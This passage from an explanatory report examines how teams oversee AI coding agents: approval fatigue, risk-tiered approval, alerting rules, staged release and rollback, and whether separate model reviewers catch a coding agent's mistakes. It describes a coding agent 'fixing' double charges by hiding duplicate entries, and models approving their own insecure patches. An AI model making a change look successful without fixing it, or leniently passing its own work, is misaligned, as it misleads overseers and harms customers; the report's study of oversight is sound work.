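Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may prefer another approach, but the rejection rate shows that people read the plans and disagree with some of them.

It also fits what Wu and colleagues found about why developers interrupt their agents. The most common reason, which 65 percent gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34 percent mentioned an agent about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to be most useful for judging what the user actually meant, which the second camp's checkers struggled with, and least useful for filtering shell commands. An engineer who read the coding agent's plan to hide duplicate entries in the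 order history might well have objected before the agent wrote any code.

That chance is smaller if the engineer relies on the tests instead of judging the change. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. An approval given on that basis adds the approver's name to the test result but no new information. The developers also supervised agents in ways that a count of approvals would miss, such as restricting an agent before it started, planning with it and watching it work.

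The cost of routine requests is easier to see with some arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, c the chance that the person catches it, L the loss if nobody does, and r the cost of asking, including the delay. Leaving aside good actions that the person wrongly refuses:

value of asking = p × c × L − r

Suppose the coding agent asks to delete charge records, with a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 mistake, and each approval request costs $20. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 17 percent early in a session, which makes asking worth 0.01 × 0.17 × 50,000 − 20 = $65. After 50 requests their rate was 5 percent, which makes it worth 0.01 × 0.05 × 50,000 − 20 = $5. If fatigue explains the drop, the earlier routine requests removed nearly all the value of asking about the deletion.

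Naming an approver can even make matters worse, because an engineer who had eight seconds and a line of shell text to go on takes the blame for a decision that nobody really made. This is a good argument against asking people to approve everything, but a weaker one against the camp's actual proposal, in which a named engineer rules on a small number of production changes. None of these studies measured that arrangement. Despite its evidence against manual approval, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

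A team could measure how often its approvers catch bad requests by occasionally adding harmless imitations to the queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the approvers let most of these through, their approval is not working as a check.

### Which actions need a person

Risk-tiered approval reserves people's attention for the actions where a mistake would cost most. L3M, the Amazon runtime, already sorts actions by whether it can undo them. A team also has to consider how many customers an action could affect. The payment service might use these tiers:

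| What a mistake could do | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Waste the agent's work | Editing a draft fix on its own branch | None |
| Harm customers until a rollback | Releasing the double-charge fix | One named engineer |
| Cause permanent or very large harm | Deleting charge records | The owner of the data and a second person |

Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents require an additional human review for high-risk changes, and 65 percent want an agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code. *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjusting how much freedom coding agents get, began with a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened.

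The tier determines who must approve an action, but not how soon. Deleting old charge records requires approval from two people, and both may be asleep when the agent requests it.

### Wake, queue or log

Engineers who run large services worked out when to interrupt a person long before they had agents. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* sorts monitoring output into alerts, which need a person immediately; tickets, which need a person but can wait; and logs, which nobody reads until there is a reason to. In a pipeline of agents, the equivalents are waking someone now, queuing the matter for working hours, and only logging it.

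Google's engineers wake a colleague only when a problem is urgent and the person can do something about it that takes thought. If the response is always the same, a program should carry it out. Finding the cause of an incident, repairing it and writing it up takes about six hours on average, so the engineers allow at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift.

Google's 2018 follow-up workbook suggests waking someone when a service has used 2 percent of its monthly error budget in one hour, and opening a ticket when it has used 10 percent in three days. For the payment service, which has a four-week budget of 10,000 failures, that means a call after 200 failures in an hour and a ticket after 1,000 in three days.

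Agents add reasons to stop that older services didn't have. Most of them call for a person's decision without calling for it at night.

- An irreversible action. The pipeline holds it and queues the request. It wakes someone only if holding the action is itself doing harm, for instance if a leaked key stays valid until somebody approves its permanent removal.
- Repeated vetoes. After three refusals of the same change, the maker and the checker probably disagree about the task. The pipeline stops the retries, as Claude Code does after a run of denials, and queues the dispute.
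- Checkers that disagree. This means two checkers giving opposite answers to the same question. A security reviewer's objection to a change that a style reviewer has passed is an ordinary veto. The change waits, and a person sees both answers.
- A spent budget. An agent that has used its allowance of time, money or model calls is often stuck. The pipeline saves the work and stops. It wakes someone if the run has left the live service half changed.
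- A missing approver. The request goes to a named deputy. The pipeline calls someone at night only if customers are suffering while it waits.

Wu and colleagues' findings support the budget condition. Of the respondents who had stepped in because an agent took too much time or money, 63 percent wanted it to check in when it took longer or cost more than expected, compared with 20 percent of the others. Ambiguous instructions also belong on the list, since 57 percent of respondents wanted agents to pause for them, but they can nearly always wait until morning.

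Whether to wake someone always depends on the state of the live service. A change to a help page can wait even after three vetoes, but the pipeline should wake someone if the vetoed change is the only available fix for a fault that is charging customers twice. Ordinary code should set the urgency level from the monitor's figures, because an agent that has misread its task will also misjudge the urgency.

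### What the request should show

Suppose the coding agent asks to delete duplicate charge records. A request that displays only the database command invites the kind of approval that Anthropic measured. A better one would look something like this:

- Action: permanently delete 1,240 charge records from the live database.
- Reason for asking: the pipeline has no way to undo this.
- Recovery: the latest backup is six hours old, and the team last restored one successfully on Monday.
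- Source: the coding agent, working on a customer's report of a double charge.
- Checks: the tests passed, but a review agent objects that 31 of the records belong to customers who really did order twice.
- Not checked: whether the finance team has already refunded anyone.
- If nobody answers: the records stay, and the request moves to the deputy at noon.

Ordinary code should fill in the number of records, the age of the backup and the test results, because the agent's summary will repeat whatever the agent has misunderstood. The line about what nobody has checked follows a rule that AI assistants working on the Linux kernel must state plainly what they could not build or test. Maintainers had been losing too much time to unverified reports.

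A survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for showing the details. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The survey can't show whether reading diffs caused this, because developers who were already careful may have been more likely to read them.

The engineer should also be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach, a distinction Salerno and colleagues recommend. If the engineer refuses only this command, the agent may reasonably look for another way to delete the same records. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a person may have clicked "yes" twenty times out of tiredness. Each approval should cover the exact action on the screen. One developer they interviewed had approved an action, and the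 agent then did something the developer didn't expect.

### If nobody answers

A workflow engine can hold a queued request for days, but someone has to be responsible for it while it waits, so an unanswered request should pass to a deputy at a set time. The pipeline should never treat a lack of response as approval for an irreversible action.

A night call needs a faster escalation chain. Google's book gives five minutes as a typical response time for services where customers notice every minute, and 30 minutes for less pressing ones. If the engineer on duty at the payment service doesn't acknowledge the call within five minutes, the pipeline calls a second engineer. If neither answers, the pipeline takes a fallback step that the team approved during working hours, such as pausing new card payments. The pause loses sales, but the company can explain a closed checkout to customers more easily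 than another night of double charges.

Approving the fallback beforehand keeps a person responsible for it and gives engineers time to think, which they would not have if they were woken at three in the morning to decide.

### Four hundred actions a night

Suppose the payment service's agents take 400 actions between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., and the pipeline escalates 2 percent of them. If every escalation triggers a phone call, the engineer on duty gets an average of 400 × 0.02 = 8 calls a night, four times Google's limit of two. If the escalations occur independently, the engineer would get two calls or fewer on only about one night in 76.

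Here is one such night, sorted by the rules above.

| Event | What the pipeline does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent asks to delete duplicate charge records | Holds the deletion | Queue |
| The review agent vetoes a change to the refund email for the third time | Stops the retries | Queue |
| Two review agents disagree about a change to the login page | Holds the change | Queue |
| A run that writes new tests spends its budget | Saves the work and stops | Queue |
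| The approver of a library update is on leave | Passes the request to a deputy | Queue |
| An agent asks for a folder outside its permissions, then finishes without it | Refuses access | Log |
| The review agent's provider fails once | Tries again and gets a verdict | Log |
| Duplicate payments climb after a release, and the rollback fails its confirmation step | Blocks further releases and calls the engineer | Wake |

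An event should wake someone only if its harm will grow before morning and a person can do something that the pipeline can't or may not do. The five queued events fail the first condition because the pipeline can safely hold them, and the two logged events need no decision. A successful rollback would not have required waking anyone either. The failed rollback is the only one of the eight events that meets both conditions, since customers are losing money by the minute and the engineer can find out why the old version won't start.

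One call in 400 actions is a rate of 0.25 percent. Even at that rate, chance alone would push about 8 percent of nights over the limit of two calls. Real faults also cluster, because one broken release can set off a dozen alarms. The pipeline should therefore combine alarms with the same cause into a single call.

The engineer still finds five decisions waiting at breakfast and can give each one ten minutes. If the company runs ten times as many agents under the same rules, the engineer will get ten calls in the night and have fifty decisions to read in the morning, which will take more than eight hours. Extra approvers would help for a while. Beyond that, the team has to make more of its agents' actions easy to reverse, so that fewer need approval.

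## The case for few blocking gates and fast repair

The fourth camp argues that if engineers can reverse most of what their agents do within minutes, most changes should go ahead without anyone's permission, and the team should focus on noticing the bad ones quickly. This camp keeps a few blocking gates, mostly automatic ones that finish in seconds.

### A queue that never empties

Suppose the payment service's agents open 50 pull requests a day and its engineers can review 40. The backlog grows by ten a day. After four working weeks, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one needs five days to reach the front. As the main branch changes, the waiting changes start to conflict with it, so agents have to rework and resubmit them. Customers also keep running into faults that sound fixes in the queue would correct.

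Reviewers can keep up by skimming, but then the gate catches less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

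The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, though it should have risen if the missing reviews had mattered a great deal. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is probably the camp's best evidence, but automated review spread from about 19 to 84 percent of changes over the same period, so the code did not go unchecked. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

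Many open-source projects seem to have taken the same position without announcing a policy. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review of any kind, and only 16 percent showed a person taking part.

The worst review backlogs are reported by companies that sell a remedy for them. LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams, found that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports that 45 percent of respondents in a survey sponsored by an AI review company named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck.

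### A million lines in five months

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small team at OpenAI started in an empty repository in late August 2025, with a rule that no person would write any of its code. After five months the repository held about a million lines, all written by Codex, including the tests, release tools and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, had steered about 1,500 merged pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but nobody built a handwritten version for comparison.

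Lopopolo said in the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that the first month and a half went ten times slower than manual work. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked what tool or information it lacked and had Codex build it. Eventually Codex could start a private copy of the product for each change, read its logs, and record one video of a bug and another of the repair.

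An engineer describes a task. Codex writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents to review it and revises it until they are satisfied. Often it then merges the change itself. People may review a change but don't have to, and most human review happens after the merge. Lopopolo compares this to running a 500-person organisation, where a leader reads a sample of the code to see what the teams are struggling with.

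At first the coding agent gave in to every comment from the reviewing agents, and some changes never reached a final version. The team told the reviewers to favor merging and leave out minor points, and let the coding agent defer or reject comments. The coding agent must respond to the reviewers but need not agree with them, so they do not have a veto.

Lopopolo favors blocking so little because agents work much faster than people can pay attention, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". When a test fails at random, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less.

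Some rules still blocked changes. Each area of the product has a fixed set of layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Linters and structural tests enforce this, along with rules on naming, logging, file size and reliability. Their error messages include repair instructions, so the agent can fix a blocked change quickly without the engineers' help. Lopopolo thinks the team could not work as fast without this strict structure.

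The team enforces other rules less strictly. Lopopolo said of Symphony, the team's system for assigning work to agents, that there was little need to write code that makes an agent wait for the tests, because a one-line instruction that they must pass is enough. Engineers in the first camp would say that an agent can ignore such an instruction.

A person also keeps a veto over releases. The product is a desktop application, and the team doesn't release each change as it merges. Someone chooses which merged changes go into a release, and someone must approve a smoke test, a quick check that the main functions work, before users get it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about merging without human review, but much weaker evidence for sending unreviewed changes straight to a payment service's customers.

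Letting changes through also allowed poor code to spread as Codex copied it from one place to another. The engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning it up. Agents now search for such code and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment, and doesn't know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

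In OpenAI's April follow-up, *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report that merged pull requests rose sixfold on some teams in their first three weeks with Symphony. Engineers gave up the ability to correct an agent partway through a task, and some results were wrong. Engineers still handle ambiguous work in direct sessions with Codex. The count of merged pull requests doesn't show how many were faulty, which is what advocates of few blocking gates most need to know.

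In *Harness Engineering* (2026), published on Martin Fowler's website, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, raises a related objection. Böckeler writes that the measures Lopopolo describes protect the internal quality of the code, but finds no verification that the product does what it should. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain software. The criticism about verification is slightly too strong, because Codex does operate the product to check its repairs. But the same agent decides what the video should show, and it may have misunderstood the bug. Böckeler's fuller article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), argues that teams giving agents this much freedom rely heavily on tests the agents wrote, and that such tests aren't good enough yet.

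### StrongDM drops the human reviewer

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to other systems, went further. Its co-founder Justin McCarthy set up a three-person team in July 2025. The team's two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

The team replaced review with simulation. Its agents built working imitations of six outside services, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive, and simulated users test the software against them, following scenarios often stored outside the codebase. The team can run thousands of these scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service. StrongDM still has gates, but people no longer operate them. Its approach fits the second camp about as well as the fourth, since it uses a model to judge whether each simulated user would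 have been satisfied.

This approach replaces human attention with computing power, which is expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, was impressed when he visited the team in October 2025, but found the method far less interesting if it adds $20,000 a month per engineer. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the policy reverses how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

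McCarthy gives no figures for defects, outages or security flaws. Delinea, a security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM a month after McCarthy's post (Delinea, 2026), but the sale doesn't show whether the unreviewed code was safe.

### What replaces prior approval

A team that approves less in advance needs ways to limit the harm from a bad change and to undo it.

In a staged release, the pipeline first gives the new version to a small share of customers, often called a canary group, and compares their results with everyone else's. If nothing looks wrong, it widens the release in steps. Ordinary code should choose the group, because an agent that picks its own test customers can pick ones who are unlikely to expose problems.

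If the payment service's ten million requests every four weeks are all payments, one percent of them is about 150 an hour. If a new version released to that one percent charges one customer in 200 twice, the group needs about 600 payments, or four hours, for a 95 percent chance that the fault shows up. By then about three customers have paid double, compared with about 300 if everyone had received the new version. For a fault that affects one payment in 20,000, the same group would need nearly 17 days to reach that 95 percent chance, and few teams will wait that long.

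The first group can also be the company's own staff. According to Willison's notes on a session about Claude Code, Anthropic gives new features to its employees first and releases only those they keep using. Its engineers still review critical changes by hand.

A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the service is running. The payment team can install the double-charge fix with its flag off, turn it on for one percent of customers, and turn it off again in seconds. Anyone who can change the flag can release the code, so a coding agent that can edit flags can release code even if the team restricts who may deploy.

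The payment service's monitor can already start a rollback automatically when a release exceeds a limit the team set in advance, such as twice the old version's rate of duplicate payments. This limit lets the team assess a single release within hours, while an error budget covers the whole service over weeks. Rollback works only if the old version can still read the data, so a release that changes how the database stores payments may need to support both formats for a while.

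**Compensating actions.** Restoring old code doesn't reverse what the new code has already done. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for this in 1987, which they called a saga. It splits a long job into steps that each take effect at once, and pairs each step with an action that counteracts it. An order might consist of these steps:

1. Reserve the goods. (To compensate, release them.)
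2. Charge the card. (To compensate, refund it.)
3. Book the courier. (To compensate, cancel the booking.)

If the courier booking fails, the pipeline works backwards through the completed steps, refunding the card and then releasing the goods. No step has to hold its resources while the others decide, which databases must do in two-phase commit. But other people can see and act on the unfinished order. For example, a customer who notices the charge may spend less that evening, and the later refund won't change that. The refund and other compensating actions must eventually succeed, so the pipeline must be able to retry them without repeating their effects, such as refunding the customer twice.

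### A veto used later

Anyone who can roll back a release can veto any change after it ships. A veto before release delays every change, whereas a rollback interrupts only the changes that draw an objection, after some customers have already used them.

In the first section's table, the monitor has no veto but may trigger the rollback, so it has more power over releases than its row suggests. The engineer on duty can also trigger it, including for reasons the monitor doesn't measure. After a rollback, the deployment step should refuse that version until a person clears it. Otherwise, the coding agent could release it again five minutes later.

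Letting a monitor roll back changes can also do harm. Rolling back a security fix reopens the vulnerability, and a monitor with too low a threshold will keep removing good changes until engineers ignore it or switch it off. For some changes, the team may want the monitor only to pause the rollout and leave the decision to roll back to an engineer.

Whoever writes the code shouldn't control the measures used to check it. At OpenAI, Codex writes the dashboards for the live product and also responds to its alarms. This lets it find and fill gaps in the monitoring quickly, but a misunderstanding can enter both the code and the measure meant to expose it. The payment service could let its agents propose new measures while allowing only an engineer to change the rollback limits.

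### When a gate is worth the wait

The earlier calculation for approval requests works for every kind of gate. As before, p is the chance that a change is harmful and L is the loss avoided by catching it. Here d is the share of harmful changes that the gate catches, and c is the cost of the gate for each change, mostly waiting. The gate pays when

p × d × L > c

If 1 percent of changes are harmful and the gate catches 60 percent of those, it is worth accepting up to 0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $300 of delay per change when each harmful change would cause a $50,000 loss, but only up to $3 when the loss would be $500.

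The rule explains why OpenAI kept its linters. A check that takes seconds is worth running even if it prevents only small losses. A person's review takes far longer, so it has to prevent larger losses to be worthwhile. The backlog makes review less worthwhile because a longer queue raises c and hurried reviewers lower d.

However, c is easy to overstate. Octopus Deploy's *Code review isn't your bottleneck, even with AI* reports that 92 percent of teams release changes in batches. If a change that passes review on Monday won't reach customers until Thursday, a day's wait for review doesn't delay its release. Octopus Deploy sells deployment software, so it has an interest in placing the bottleneck at deployment, but the point is sound.

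Fast repair reduces the loss L. Suppose a fault would cost $50,000 if it reached every customer and $500 if it reached only one percent before a rollback. Staged release then cuts the value of the gate from $300 to $3, provided the monitor detects the fault. If the monitor catches a share m of harmful changes, the average loss is m × 500 + (1 − m) × 50,000.

| Harmful changes the monitor catches | Average loss | Delay the gate justifies, per change |
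|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 | $3 |
| 90% | $5,450 | $33 |
| 50% | $25,250 | $152 |
| None | $50,000 | $300 |

If a review costs $25 in time and delay, it is worth doing once the monitor misses more than about 7 percent of harmful changes. These figures apply if reviewers are equally good at catching faults the monitor would detect and faults it wouldn't. If they catch only faults the monitor would detect, the review is worth about $3 at best, so reviewers should spend their time on what the monitor can't measure.

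The rule also supports risk tiers like those in the previous section. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026), whose company sells tools for merging code, recommends merging routine library updates automatically and saving close review for changes that alter behavior, touch shared code or would be hard to roll back.

### Losses that stay large

Staged release helps when the harm grows with the number of customers affected. But one reader is enough to leak a secret, so even a very small first group barely reduces the harm, L. Checking for secrets before release is therefore worth a considerable delay.

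Deleted data can be just as hard to recover, as in the incidents described earlier, but the team can often redesign the deletion to make it reversible. If the coding agent may only mark charge records as deleted, and a separate job erases them after 30 days, the team can undo a mistake during that time and only the final erasure needs approval. Damaged data is harder to repair, because if a faulty version has written wrong amounts for a week, restoring last week's backup also erases a week of genuine payments.

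Payment errors can only sometimes be fully undone. A refund returns the money from a double charge, but it may arrive after the charge has pushed the customer into an overdraft or made their rent late. Money paid out to a fraudster may be gone for good. Releasing a change to a small group first reduces the number of people affected, but a single large transfer can exceed the expected loss from an ordinary fault. The payment service could therefore let small refunds go through and hold large payouts for approval.

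The case for few gates and fast repair is weakest for faults that no monitor measures. A security hole may not change any monitored metric until an attacker finds it. By then the agents may have built hundreds of changes on top of it, making a simple rollback impossible. Böckeler asks whether checks that never raise an alarm indicate high quality or poor detection. The same doubt applies to the flat rate of reversals that He and colleagues found.

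This system would have let through the coding agent's change that hid duplicate entries in the order history. The monitor rolls a change back only when the rate of duplicate payments rises, and hiding the entries would have left that rate unchanged. Complaints might even have fallen, because customers could no longer see the second entry. A better rule would require a stated measure that each repair should improve. The pipeline could turn the double-charge fix on for a tenth of customers and withdraw it unless their rate of duplicate payments falls.

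## Does a separate checker catch what the maker missed?

A monitor that counts duplicate payments would not have stopped the fix that hid duplicate entries, so a reviewer still has to read the change. A second language model in that role helps only when it catches faults the first model missed, which happens less often the more the two models' mistakes overlap.

### What overlap does to the arithmetic

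Take three checkers that each miss 30 percent of faults, and suppose all three must approve a change. If their errors are independent, 2.7 percent of faults get through, and if they always err together, 30 percent do. Now suppose half of all faults are shared blind spots, on which the three either all catch the fault or all miss it, while on the other half they err independently:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% = 16.35%

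Extra checkers barely improve this. Even with ten of them, the shared half still lets through 15 percent of all faults.

A review agent may miss 30 percent of faults in general but far more of the faults a particular coding agent makes, because whatever misled the coding agent can also mislead the reviewer. If both wrongly take "charged twice" to mean two entries on a screen, the review agent's good record on other faults won't help it catch the mistake.

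### Exam questions and forecasts

The largest body of evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards to examine questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

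Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for who built them. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in models' errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. In a pipeline where any one checker can block an answer, a single correct model could have stopped most of the wrong answers, but any mistaken model could also have stopped a right one.

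Forecasts show the same tendency. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

### Programs that fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-launch program without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, even though code can be wrong in many more ways than the answer to a question with three wrong options.

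Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed a screening test, then ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same mistake. The specification asked about the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they computed the circle through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in all three languages.

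Voting still reduced failures: a single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. However, more than half of the failures behind the single-program average came from one program, which failed 10,469 times, and majority voting works best when only one program is wrong. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs made the same mistakes.

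*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have given. Three programs from the same model achieved 27 percent of that gain, and three from different models achieved 44 percent. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that telling a second copy of the coding agent that it is the reviewer won't do much to make its mistakes differ from the first copy's.

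The overlap in failures was greater on edge cases, the unusual inputs where a checker is most needed. It was also greater than the test results suggested. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but when Nogueira and colleagues read the code, they found that most of the programs were based on the same misconception.

It is unclear whether better models will reduce the overlap in errors. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 errors from seven models and found that error patterns varied substantially between models. However, these were compilation errors and crashes, which a compiler or a test run can reveal without a second model.

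### Two reviewers and 150 planted errors

All these experiments tested models on producing answers or code. A model may recognise a mistake when reading that it would make when writing, so the overlap between reviewers has to be measured directly. For code review, one small experiment did this in March 2026, and a larger one followed in October. The AI Corner wrote that summer that no public measurement appeared to exist, which was nearly right, as there had been only the March experiment.

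The October experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. Claude and models from OpenAI and Google reviewed the work in fresh sessions, and a program then matched their findings to the planted errors.

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
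|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 clearly beat two Claude reviews, but 65 of the 150 planted errors got past both models. GPT-5.4 missed 57 percent of all the planted errors and 69 percent of the 94 that Claude had missed. If their misses had been independent, the two would have found about 96 errors between them instead of 85.

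The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work in the original session. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. On the code alone, a fresh Claude session scored highest, but the outside models did better on the tutorials.

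A reviewer model from another company can also introduce mistakes. About 9 percent of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these were reports that a real tool or feature did not exist. If such a reviewer has a veto, it may block a sound fix because the fix uses a library released after the reviewer's training. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) documents that model reviewers more generally tend to report faults in correct code, and that more detailed prompts make this worse.

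Song's results need cautious reading. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result of any single run depends heavily on chance. All the material was in Korean, but in the run used for the table Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, and the matching program may have undercounted the errors those reviews caught. According to Song's logs, Claude also planted the errors. They therefore weren't blind spots, because Claude had the right answer when it inserted the wrong one. Claude may find it harder to catch mistakes it makes unintentionally.

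The March experiment came closer to testing real blind spots. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five functions, and each bug broke a specialist rule that the code didn't mention. Four reviewing tools examined every function five times.

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
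| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Medical code accepted as a main diagnosis when it can't be one | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ship identification number checked wrongly | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bill calculated wrongly | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Adding Codex to Claude would have caught nothing new, even though different companies make them. Adding Gemini would have caught the fuel bug, which Claude had justified in all five runs by stating the swapped figures as the official rule. No combination would have caught the medical bug. Five bugs are too few to establish rates, and Zietsman chose them to test the idea. Still, the experiment shows why "use a different model" is incomplete advice. A second model helps when it has information the first lacks, and some rules, such as a company's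 unpublished refund policy, aren't in any model's training data.

### A fresh context

The easiest way to separate a checker from a maker is to start a new session, and there is good evidence that reviewing in the original session makes reviews worse. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and other actions, either in a new conversation or straight after producing them. In one coding test, the model rated a working patch above a broken one 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, but only 89 percent of the time when it rated its patch in the same response that produced it. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve an insecure patch if they had just written it.

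Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably reduce the leniency. It came from the patch appearing in the model's own earlier output, and telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. A team that tests its reviewer on a stored set of faulty patches can easily miss this problem, because the effect is much weaker on work from other models or people.

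Labels may matter more when quality is a matter of taste. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of story ideas and rate each other's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the models' apparent preference for their own choices disappeared after Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of each set, the strictness of each judge, and two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Labelling a set "your own selection" raised its scores and labelling it the work of "another language model" lowered them, even when the labels were false. The gap was roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points. Leaving the author's name out of a review request avoids this bias and takes no extra work.

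Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, offers the most favourable account of a model checking itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2026) reports that the company's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes. About 58 percent of them are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. The review works best when the coding and review agents share no context beforehand.

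Walden Yan gives two reasons why a separate reviewer can catch what the coding agent missed. First, after hours of work, the coding agent's context is full of old commands and abandoned ideas, and models make worse decisions as their context grows. Second, a reviewer that starts from the diff has to work out what the code does, so it may question an insecure instruction that the coding agent followed. Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026) adds that having Devin fix what the reviewer finds "massively increased" the company's internal spending on tokens, but left its pull requests with far fewer bugs.

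Cognition sells both agents, and it doesn't report how many bugs the reviewer misses. The two bugs the reviewer finds per pull request could be two of three or two of twenty. The figures are still good evidence that a model can find some of its own mistakes, but they don't show that it finds most of them.

The reviewer in this arrangement has no veto. Devin, the coding agent, decides which findings to act on, based on the user's instructions. This prevents endless rounds of review and unrequested work, but an agent that has misread its task could dismiss a correct finding.

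### Different information

A reviewer with a fresh context can still inherit a mistake from the material it reads. Suppose the payment service's triage agent summarises the complaint as "duplicate entries in order history". The coding agent and the review agent will both judge the fix against that summary, so hiding the entries will look like a success to both, even if they run on different companies' models. A reviewer that sees only the diff can't tell from it that the customer had lost money either.

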